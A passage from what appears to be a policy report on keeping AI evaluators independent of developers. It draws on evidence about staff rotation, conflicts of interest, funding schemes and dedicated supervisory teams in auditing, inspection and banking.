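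*Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants whose partners changed at random every round. With changing partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds that ended in a corrupt decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Both differences were statistically significant. Officials with changing partners also seemed less willing to return a favour after an offer, although this result is weaker among offers of similar size.

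In later experiments, rotation also reduced corrupt decisions, but in different ways. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek 2020), officials had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. By contrast, Abbink had found that firms offered less under rotation, while officials rejected bribes about as often as they did without it. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners changed. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

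These experiments support rotation only as a safeguard against exchanges of favours that depend on the same two people meeting again. AI evaluation differs from the game in ways that probably weaken rotation's effect. Abbink's players couldn't recognise one another, whereas a developer knows who is on the evaluating team. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator rotated away from one may well be assigned to it again. The developer can also still reward the evaluating organisation for a mild report after the person who wrote it has moved on.

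Abbink's experiment also did not capture the knowledge that AI evaluators lose when they rotate to a new developer, because his officials could decide honestly without knowing anything about the firm.

### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their readings were false, and Abbink's officials knew which decision harmed others. But an evaluator judging whether a safeguard is good enough may favour the developer without realising it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) tested whether people can set aside the interests of the side they work for when they have good reason to.

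In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about the company. The advisers first gave their clients public advice on its price. Each adviser then wrote an estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The panel had valued the company at $14 million.

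The advisers had a reason to make their private estimates accurate and nothing to gain from helping their clients. But the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

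Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's result, and some hoped for future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates, but it did affect their public advice. Advisers who hoped for future business were the least likely to endorse the client's figure unchanged, but two thirds of the changes they suggested would have moved it further in the client's favour.

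A second experiment with another 112 people kept the fee fixed and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Closeness made no significant difference, although advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased. Each experiment had only 56 advisers split among six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship. The results are therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can safely become friends with a developer's staff.

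The remaining experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms. They judged five difficult accounting cases after reading that either the company or an outside investor had hired them. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. Working out their own answer before seeing the company's made no difference. This gives little support to the idea that evaluators will be more independent if they form their own view before reading a developer's risk report, though the experiment was a short exercise on paper.

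These auditors had reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's former auditor, and the title on their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the underlying process moral seduction, because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

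The company valuation experiments are an imperfect guide to how AI evaluators behave. The advisers had already argued for one side in public and may have wanted their private estimates to match. Nobody faced punishment for a wrong answer. AI evaluators don't normally begin by arguing that a model is safe. But an evaluator who has helped a developer design its safeguards, or advised it on its safety case, is in a similar position when she later has to judge that work. This supports separating advisers from assessors, even if the body trusts all of them.

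Penalties and bonuses are less promising against this kind of bias, and rotation may not help much if each new evaluator starts out seeing herself as working for the developer. A second assessor can still help if she hasn't advised the developer and doesn't depend on it.

Better incentives made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat trial, which Duflo and colleagues presented partly as a test of the claim that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are involved in a client's interests. This result need not contradict Moore and colleagues. An auditor who writes down a reading within the legal limit without taking a measurement does so deliberately, and can stop when it no longer pays. The advisers in the valuation experiments were already being paid to be accurate and didn't know how to correct themselves.

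### Proposals for choosing and paying AI evaluators

Several writers have proposed central assignment and payment for AI audits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on audits in other industries and concluded that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also proposed an oversight board that could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether to require rotation. They found the field evidence on rotation mixed. Their examples of audit problems include the hiring software company HireVue, which controlled both the scope of its audit and the publicity about the results.

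Central assignment of private auditors would be unusual in any industry. Raji and colleagues compared ten American schemes for third-party audits, from organic food to nursing homes. In all six that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. Regulators chose the auditors only when the auditors were public officials. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Raji and colleagues say the Gujarat auditors were paid from a government-distributed pool, but according to Duflo and colleagues, the researchers raised the money for the study. The trial therefore doesn't show that a government or an industry would keep paying for such a system.

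Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer give a common fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with one company would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

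This would stop a developer from punishing an assessor by cancelling her contract, but developers could still jointly pressure the fund, for example by threatening to leave it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, to provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. The fund's independence would therefore depend on who appoints its managers and whether companies can withdraw after a damaging report.

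A different debate concerns private verifiers, which are companies or nonprofits that a government would license to certify AI developers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most of these plans developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it from liability.

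The essay also sets out a serious reply from supporters of private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of "regulatory markets", would have the government set safety outcomes and hold private regulators accountable for them. Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology and competition to push them to improve their methods.

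Competition can improve methods only if the buyer wants better ones. Gujarat had private auditors, state certification and strong price competition, which resulted in audits too cheap to include the pollution measurements. But its regulator rarely used its power to punish false reports. A government that regularly back-checked verifiers and withdrew licences might get better results while still letting developers choose their verifiers. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors have more reputation to lose in a market with only a few firms, although they think American experience shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

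A licensing authority could combine competition with central assignment by letting verifiers compete on methods, then assigning them to developers itself and giving more work to those whose findings had held up. This would keep much of what Hadfield and Ball value about private verifiers, but remove the developer's power to reward a lenient one, a power that the argument from expertise does not depend on.

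The essay in *AI Frontiers* favours mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk can lose its own money, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately. This works less well for disasters too large for any insurer to pay for. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurance, but warn that it is harder to arrange for AI than for an industry such as car manufacturing, because AI risks are systemic and global.

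### From pollution readings to judgements about AI risk

The Gujarat results apply best to tests that someone else can repeat. A second evaluator can run the same cyberattack test on the same version of a model and compare the success rates. Even then, a lower score from the first evaluator could reflect leniency or just less skill at getting the model to perform.

Evaluators have to weigh incomplete evidence to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate or how likely a model is to work against its developer, and no instrument can later measure the true answer. Raji and colleagues recommend narrowing such questions, for instance by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a specific provision of housing law rather than whether it is biased. AI evaluators can do some of this by agreeing in advance which results would count as a failure, though narrow questions can miss dangers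 that nobody thought to specify.

An evaluating body could instead compare an evaluator's judgement with that of an independent panel, as Moore and colleagues did with their professors. Over many cases, this can reveal a bias towards the developer. But paying evaluators to agree with the panel would be a mistake, because it would reward them for guessing the majority view and penalise any who noticed something new.

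Ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for unconscious bias and is also the hardest to back-check. Bonuses for accuracy and penalties for false reports therefore help least on the questions where evaluators most need protection from bias. For those questions, it matters more who chooses the evaluators and whether they have previously worked on the developer's behalf.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Few people can assess a frontier developer, and they need time to learn its systems, whereas any certified team in Gujarat could take the pollution readings in a few days a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where an auditor needs time to understand the client, although this gives the two more time to become familiar with each other.

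Finally, the factories in the trial couldn't legally refuse an audit. Those that didn't file one faced closure and the loss of water and electricity, yet about 30% still filed nothing in a given year. An AI developer can usually refuse to work with an assigned evaluator it dislikes, so central assignment would need either a legal right of access or a contract that the developer can't end after a damaging report.

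## What inspection and audit records show about familiarity, rotation and walls

Economists have used records of thousands of real assessments by inspectors, auditors and bank examiners to find out whether the same restaurant, factory or bank gets a different report from a different assessor. The assessors were doing their ordinary jobs, with their careers and clients at stake, which a laboratory game can't reproduce. But their employers rarely assigned them at random, and hardly anyone went back, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, to measure what the assessors should have found. Most of the studies can therefore show whether one assessor is more lenient than another, but not how far either is from the truth, and none of them concerns AI.

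### Returning inspectors report less

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, compared hygiene reports by Florida restaurant inspectors who were returning to a restaurant with reports by inspectors who had taken over from a colleague. They adjusted for how strict each inspector was in general, because replacing a mild inspector with a strict one would raise the number of violations reported even if being new to the restaurant made no difference. After this adjustment, they found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on her second visit.

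Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones, an explanation that doesn't require favouritism. But nobody independently checked the kitchens, so the newcomers may have been overzealous in recording some of the extra violations. A count of violations also doesn't show whether the returning inspectors missed anything dangerous.

Money and familiarity both affect factory audits. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, wages and fire safety. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits that the standard forbids.

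Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so they could compare each factory with itself. They counted only violations that the company's auditors interpret the same way in every country.

An average audit listed 6.5 violations. The number was 4% lower, at 6.2, when at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, and 8% lower, at 5.9, when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. These estimates account for factories improving from one audit to the next. A factory's fourth audit typically listed nearly three fewer violations than its first. Because an auditor can only return to a factory that has already been audited, this improvement would otherwise have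 looked like leniency by returning auditors.

The comparison depends on how the company chose its auditors. Its managers told Short and colleagues that they assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. If so, returning auditors should not have been sent more often to better-run factories. But if managers also often sent people back to factories where the last visit had gone smoothly, part of the 4% would reflect the factories and not the auditors. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and according to the interviews they didn't base that decision on a factory's violations.

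The 8% effect in the supply-chain audits seems small beside the false reporting in Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors as well as paying them. In the supply-chain audits, the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit. A company that pays its assessor but can't choose it has less to offer in return for a mild report, so the 8% may understate what happens when a developer both chooses and pays its evaluator.

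A team's skills mattered about as much as familiarity. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so about two courses would offset the 0.3 fewer violations reported by a team with a returning auditor. Teams with more experienced auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Teams that included women reported 6–7% more violations than all-male teams. An evaluating body that neglects training could easily lose as much as it gains from rotating its staff.

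Replacing only part of a team at a time could preserve a body's knowledge of a developer, but a few newcomers may not be enough to restore a fresh view. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been to the site before, and their results were similar when they left out audits by a single person. However, the study doesn't compare teams with one returning member to teams in which everyone had returned.

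Managers at several auditing companies told the researchers that they rarely worried about sending the same auditor back to a factory. Some liked to, because an auditor who knows the factory can finish sooner and more cheaply. An AI evaluation organisation with only a few days on site and too many documents to read has an even stronger reason to send someone who already knows the developer.

### Examiners who take turns

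Strict and lenient supervisors are hard to compare when companies can choose between them. American banks can have a state or a national charter, and the choice determines who supervises them. The mortgage lender Countrywide Financial moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007, after its existing supervisor had begun to examine its property appraisals more closely. If weak banks seek out lenient supervisors, those supervisors' ratings reflect both their leniency and the weakness of the banks they attract. Strict supervisors will look stricter than they are if they mostly visit banks that are already in trouble.

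A fixed schedule removes both problems. Since the mid-1990s, most healthy state-chartered banks have had an examination every 12 or 18 months, with state and federal examiners taking turns. A bank with bad loans can't bring forward the state's turn, and federal examiners who have heard rumours can't bring forward their own. Over many banks and years, bad loans and recessions should fall about equally often in state and federal turns. A persistent gap between state and federal ratings must then come from the examiners, or from how banks prepare for them.

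Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare ratings from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (the best) to 5, based on six components that include its capital, the quality of its loans and its management. The ratings have consequences for the bank, such as higher premiums for deposit insurance. Both groups of examiners apply the same scale, but they changed ratings in different directions:

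| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its typical variation over time. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. On average, federal examiners downgraded banks and state examiners then partly reversed the downgrades.

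Banks also behaved differently under federal and state examiners. After a federal examination, they reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. If these adjustments made banks look healthier, the true gap between the examiners is larger than the gap in their ratings. Federal examiners might also have given banks lower ratings because they expected state examiners to be lenient next time, and a fixed schedule can't rule this out.

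The schedule shows that one group was stricter, but not which group was right, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks. States with a larger gap between the two groups' ratings had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much worse than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the likelihood by 40%. Banks' lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, so there was little sign that their strictness restricted credit.

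These results make it more plausible that the states were too lenient than that the federal examiners were too harsh. They are correlations, since nobody assigned lenient examiners to some states and strict ones to others. In the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal and his co-authors say only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective, though a year earlier they said that it does.

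According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the conventional wisdom favoured this rotation because state examiners know the local economy and federal examiners have a broader view. But many banks had previously been supervised by both together, and when they moved to alternation, their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternation was more lenient than having the stricter supervisor present every time. This assumes that the stricter supervisor's view prevailed in the earlier system, which seems reasonable because a bank had to satisfy both.

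Two evaluators who take turns with a developer are therefore a poor substitute for two who examine the same model at the same time. When they alternate, the milder evaluator handles half the evaluations alone, and the developer knows in advance which ones. She can also reopen issues the stricter one had settled.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the local economy was the strongest influence on how much more lenient state examiners were than federal ones. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, this gap was about 50% larger. State officials apparently hesitated to crack down on banks when jobs and lending were already under threat. States that spent less on training examiners, or had fewer experienced examiners, were also more lenient.

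Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. States where more examiners later took jobs in finance were stricter, and the researchers think this is because finance hires the most capable examiners. This is reassuring but indirect evidence about job offers. The researchers took the career histories from profiles on a networking website, and an examiner may be lenient in the hope of a job she never gets.

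The explanation also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry, but the later version treats capture as unsupported. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks. Fees could explain this, because state supervisors charge banks fees that rise with their assets, while the federal agencies charge nothing for examinations. But the leniency could also arise because large banks employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily move to another supervisor.

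The bank records suggest that an assessor can be lenient even when no favour is involved. A government body that evaluates AI may want its country's developers to succeed, much as state officials wanted their local banks to survive. Rotating staff between developers wouldn't help, because everyone in the body would share that preference.

### What rotation costs

In all these records, the stricter assessor may have been someone from outside or with a different employer. Financial auditing is a closer comparison for an evaluating body that rotates its own staff. A partner in an accounting firm leads each audit, and many countries require that partner to hand over to a colleague after a fixed number of years, while the firm keeps the client and its fees.

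In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied this rule in China. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Published accounts normally don't show these corrections, so researchers elsewhere have to guess how strict an auditor was. The final sample covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to Singapore Management University.

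Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Lennox and colleagues think the departing partner cleans up the accounts because a colleague is about to see them, while the new partner brings a fresh perspective. ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, reports that the researchers found no sign that new partners were undoing their predecessors' corrections because they disagreed with them, which would also have produced more adjustments.

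The departing partner's behaviour matters for AI evaluators because she already knows the client. She has the same knowledge and friendships as the year before, but now expects someone to go through her work. She also no longer needs this client's goodwill. Either change could make her stricter, and the study can't separate them. If the expected review is the main cause, a body could get much of the benefit of rotation by telling evaluators that a colleague will take over their files at an unannounced time, and sometimes making the switch.

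American evidence points the other way. In *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found that the quality of companies' financial reporting was lower in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. The decline was more common among large clients. At accounting firms smaller than the Big 4, the difficulties lasted at least three years. Smaller offices and auditors who didn't specialise in the client's industry also struggled more.

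This pattern is consistent with new partners needing time to learn a complicated business. However, public records didn't name American audit partners, so Litt and colleagues had to infer indirectly when a partner had changed. Their comparison could also exaggerate the harm from rotation. If departing partners are unusually strict in their last year, as they were in China, their successors will look worse compared with them than with partners in mid-term.

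A larger American study found little difference either way. It used confidential data for 2008 to 2014 from the PCAOB, the American regulator of audit firms. The sample covered clients of six large audit firms, and these clients made up about 85% of the American stock market's value (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). On average, audit quality over the five-year rotation cycle was unrelated to how long the partner had served, but companies announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the first two years after a rotation.

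Restatements can be evidence of good or bad auditing. A new partner who finds an error her predecessor missed and makes the company correct it is doing her job well. A rise in restatements could show the value of a fresh look, even though most people take a restatement as a sign of a bad audit. In AI evaluation too, if a new evaluator revises her predecessor's conclusion about a model, the revision alone won't show which of them was wrong.

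A learning period matters more when terms are shorter. If new staff do weaker work for their first two years, each assessed company gets weaker work 40% of the time under a five-year term and two thirds of the time under a three-year term. Small AI evaluators probably resemble the smaller accounting offices more than the Big 4, since they have few specialists and few spare staff to brief a successor.

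A developer's training methods and safeguards can change a great deal in a year, so much of what an evaluator knows goes out of date even if she stays. Rotation therefore loses less useful knowledge than it would at a bank or a factory. The knowledge most worth keeping may be of people and records, such as which engineer runs a certain test and where the company stores failed results. A departing evaluator can write much of this down, but she will find it harder to pass on her sense of when to doubt an explanation.

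Rotation is also less effective if people come back. Chinese audit partners may return to a client after two years away. *Rotate Back or Not after Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation* reports that partners who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably than partners who hadn't served those clients before did. It also reports that clients that had faced larger adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back.

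This suggests that some clients used the end of the cooling-off period to swap a strict new partner for the old one, though a firm might also send back the old partner because the accounts had become difficult. An AI evaluating body that rotates its staff will soon have to decide when evaluators can return to a developer they previously assessed. It could require a longer absence, and it should at least stop developers from requesting a particular evaluator's return.

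### A wall between advice and judgement

An organisation faces a different problem when one part of it earns money from a company and another part judges that company. Moving staff between companies doesn't solve this. The largest test of a wall between such activities took place on Wall Street. Investment banks help companies sell shares and buy other companies. They also employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy those companies' shares. An analyst who tells investors to sell could lose the bank a client.

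In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms reached the Global Settlement with American regulators over these conflicts of interest. Rules from the New York Stock Exchange and from NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also aimed to separate research from investment banking. These rules applied to every brokerage house, whereas the settlement applied only to the ten firms (Madureira, 2004, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*).

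Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts' buy recommendations afterwards became less common and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common. This is consistent with analysts having previously praised clients' shares to please their colleagues in banking.

At the same time, however, many brokers cut their rating scales from five grades to three, which could produce a similar pattern on its own. Suppose an analyst used to rate excellent shares "strong buy" and fairly good ones "buy". If her new scale has only "buy", "hold" and "sell", she may move the fairly good shares to "hold". She will then make fewer optimistic recommendations, and each will give investors more information, even though her opinions of the companies haven't changed.

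The stock market had changed as well. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the optimism due to investment banking was especially strong during the bubble of the late 1990s. Some of it would probably have faded after the crash without any new rules. The exchange and NASD rules also covered all American brokers, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The settlement followed a public scandal, which may have made analysts more careful regardless of what their employers did about walls.

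A better comparison is between analysts whose employer does business with a company (affiliated analysts) and other analysts who cover the same company, because the market and the new scales affect both groups. If the wall worked, the gap between the groups should have narrowed. Wu, Wilson and Wu made this comparison for banks that had advised on mergers and acquisitions. They also note that regulators have since relaxed some of the settlement's provisions.

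In an earlier version of the 2009 paper, Wang, Kadan and colleagues concluded that the rules had only partly achieved their goal. After the settlement, many analysts began to label a few shares as "top picks", which restored some of the detail that the three-grade scales had removed. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that companies chosen as top picks were more likely to be clients of the analyst's own bank.

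Top picks were also better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations, so that link doesn't prove bias. A bank may know its clients unusually well, or good companies may choose good banks. It is hard to judge a wall from outside because the contact that creates a conflict of interest can also bring knowledge, and either could lead to a favourable report.

The wall also left other motives in place. Brokers still earned commissions when their customers traded, and analysts still needed company managers to talk to them. An AI evaluation body that separates its advisers from its assessors would likewise remove only the wish to protect advisory work. It would still depend on the developer for access.

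Readers may partly protect themselves against a conflict of interest if they know about it. Agrawal and Chen found that investors discounted the opinions of analysts with conflicts, even during the bubble, and found no evidence in share prices a year later that these analysts had systematically misled them. Readers of AI evaluations are less able to protect themselves. Investors can soon compare thousands of recommendations with share prices, but an AI evaluator might publish a few reports a year, and a mild conclusion about a rare danger could go unchallenged for a long time. Disclosing an evaluator's other work for a developer would help readers of its reports, but they would have little data for judging how much to discount its conclusions.

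Wall Street's rules are thus weak evidence that a wall can reduce bias. Moore and colleagues' experiments remain the stronger reason to separate advisers from assessors. Different people have to do the two jobs, because a rule about who may read which files would not reduce bias in an evaluator who did both.

### Fresh attention or freedom from influence

Across these industries, inspectors new to a site usually reported more problems than those who had been there before, and assessors reported fewer when the assessed company paid them. The effects of familiarity were modest, ranging from 4% in factories to 18% in restaurants.

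A new inspector may list more problems than her predecessor just because she is paying more attention, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that her predecessor was under the company's influence. Someone who has inspected a kitchen before remembers where the problems were and looks there again. A newcomer doesn't know which areas she can safely skip, so she checks them all.

Florida tested this explanation in effect when it gave its restaurant inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 potential violations. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) found that the devices led to 11% more detected violations in inspections from July 2003 to June 2009. Reminders don't end a friendship or remove the hope of a favour, yet the increase was not far below the 13–18% that came with a new inspector. Attention alone could therefore account for most of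 a new inspector's advantage in restaurants.

Familiarity can't account for everything in the other records. In China, departing audit partners became stricter in their last year, after years with the same client. In the supply-chain audits, auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid, even after the researchers allowed for returning auditors. State and federal bank examiners both returned repeatedly to the same banks, so neither group had the advantage of being new. Incentives, skills and the assessors' other loyalties better explain these cases.

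The distinction matters because attention is easier to restore than independence. Two members of a dedicated team could swap tasks, or a colleague could work through the evidence before reading the team's conclusions, without anyone losing what they know about the developer. A checklist could also help, but nobody has one for frontier AI that is comparable to Florida's list of 1,000 violations. Florida could write that list because hygiene inspectors largely know what can go wrong in a kitchen.

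These measures will do much less if the developer has been influencing the evaluator and her colleagues. The kinds of problems a newcomer adds can help show whether inattention or influence is the cause. Lapses of attention should affect trivial and serious problems alike, whereas influence should mostly suppress the findings most damaging to the developer. The gap between bank examiners was widest for management, which could be due to influence or to management being the hardest component to judge.

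Inspectors in Florida were already reporting less on their second visit, probably too soon for a close relationship to have formed. This casts doubt on the usual rotation period. If the same is true of AI evaluators, someone who assesses a developer's models every few months will have lost most of her fresh attention long before a three-year rotation replaces her. Assigning a new reader to each major report would restore that attention.

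## What case reports show about teams assigned to a single firm

Statistical records can show that one assessor is more lenient than another, but they seldom show what happened to an assessor's finding before the final report. Official investigators and journalists sometimes find out, usually after something has gone wrong. Four regulators have assigned dedicated staff to individual companies or sites: the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB).

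These cases bear on whether a dedicated team becomes lenient towards its assigned company, or whether the team reports what it sees and its managers then give in. Rotating the team might help with leniency, but it doesn't address the problem of managers who give in and stay in their posts.

### The New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed, a regional arm of America's central bank, supervises some of the country's largest banks. Because these banks are large and complex, each has a dedicated examination team (New York Fed, 2014), which works inside the bank. ProPublica journalist Jake Bernstein described the risk in NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. Examiners see the bank's employees every day and need information from them, which is easier to get on friendly terms, and friendliness can turn into deference.

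After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, for an outside appraisal and gave him unlimited access. According to Bernstein's summary, quoted by PBS, Beim's 2009 report found that the New York Fed had become too risk-averse and too deferential to the banks. It also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, whose push for institutional consensus too often watered down findings.

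Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire expert examiners and put them inside the biggest banks. Better examiners should find more problems, but hiring them doesn't by itself change what their bosses do with the findings.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of helping banks comply with rules, was one of the new experts. The New York Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011, and she concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reports that she based her examination on a Fed guidance letter that called for firm-wide policies on such matters.

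Segarra also secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. In a 40-minute meeting recorded the week before she lost her job, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change her conclusion about Goldman (Boing Boing, 2014, quoting ProPublica). She offered to go through her evidence with more senior officials, and said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months.

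Segarra's account has never been tested at trial. A judge dismissed her retaliation suit without ruling on the merits because the facts didn't fit the statute she had sued under, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*. Some colleagues had found her abrasive and complained. Goldman said her concerns were mistaken, and the New York Fed "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. The recordings are strong evidence of what people said in the conversations she taped, but she chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast.

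A later admission is better evidence than the tapes of where Segarra's finding was rejected. Bernstein (2015), in *High-level Fed committee overruled Carmen Segarra's finding on Goldman Sachs*, reported Dudley's statement that senior Fed officials had not accepted a conclusion endorsed by frontline examiners stationed at some of the nation's largest banks. Other examiners therefore agreed with Segarra, at least on this point.

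The political response focused on how disagreements among supervisors reach senior officials. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Dudley of telling the lead investigator to back off when Goldman was unhappy. Dudley denied that the tapes showed the Fed working incorrectly, according to Legal News (2014). The Fed had begun its own review just before the hearing. American Banker's *Fed launches review of big bank examination process* reports that the review would examine whether members of the Fed's board received enough information about the big banks, and whether they learned of differing views among supervisors.

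The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Federal Reserve Board still needed to do more to prevent capture. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the GAO mainly criticised the board for not adopting an enterprise risk management framework. Such a framework is a system for identifying risks across the whole organisation, including the risk that supervisors adopt the mindset of the bank they supervise.

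These inquiries looked at procedures and culture. None of the accounts cited here describes anyone re-examining a sample of banks, before or after the reforms, to see whether the New York Fed's findings were milder than the evidence justified. The case can therefore show how a finding met resistance, but not how lenient the New York Fed was or whether the reforms reduced that leniency.

### Where a finding gets lost

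On this evidence, the managers look more at fault than the team. An examiner on site reached an unwelcome conclusion and other examiners supported it, but their managers didn't accept it. Beim had described much the same pattern two years before Segarra arrived.

Overruling an examiner doesn't prove capture, though. Someone who oversees several teams may fairly correct an examiner who applies a rule more strictly than her colleagues do. That explanation is weaker here because examiners stationed at several large banks had endorsed the finding, but the senior officials may still have had a sound legal reason to reject it. To judge their reason, an outsider would need to see the original finding and a written explanation for the change.

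The line between team and management is also blurred, since the most senior Fed official stationed at Goldman belonged to the resident team and had authority over others in it. In This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, he calls an unusual Goldman deal "legal but shady". He had therefore noticed something wrong, and deference is a poor explanation for his private opinion. In the same programme, a New York Fed supervisor advises Segarra on how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed, so a dedicated team can pick up habits from its own employer as well as from the firm it examines.

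Case reports will tend to make managers look guiltier than teams, even if both fail equally often. When a manager overrules a finding, there is a draft, a meeting and an angry author. A team that has absorbed a bank's assumptions leaves much less evidence, because it never writes the finding down. In October 2014 the Fed's inspector general said the Fed had missed opportunities to stop the "London Whale" fiasco at JPMorgan Chase, according to Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014). A missed opportunity could come from overwork, bad priorities or a team that trusted the bank too much, and it produces no dispute for a journalist to report.

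The Goldman case does establish that a right of access isn't enough to keep evaluators independent. Goldman could not expel its examiners or stop the Fed from supervising it, whereas an AI developer can usually end an evaluation, yet Beim still found deference. Economic theory explains part of this, since a company can offer favours as well as make threats. But Beim described a cautious institution that wanted consensus, which could produce deference without any favours.

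### The FAA office that dealt with Boeing

The FAA had an office dedicated to overseeing Boeing. The agency also let some Boeing employees carry out checks on its behalf, a long-standing practice in aviation because the manufacturer has far more engineers than the regulator. Boeing paid these employees, although they were supposed to make their judgements for the FAA.

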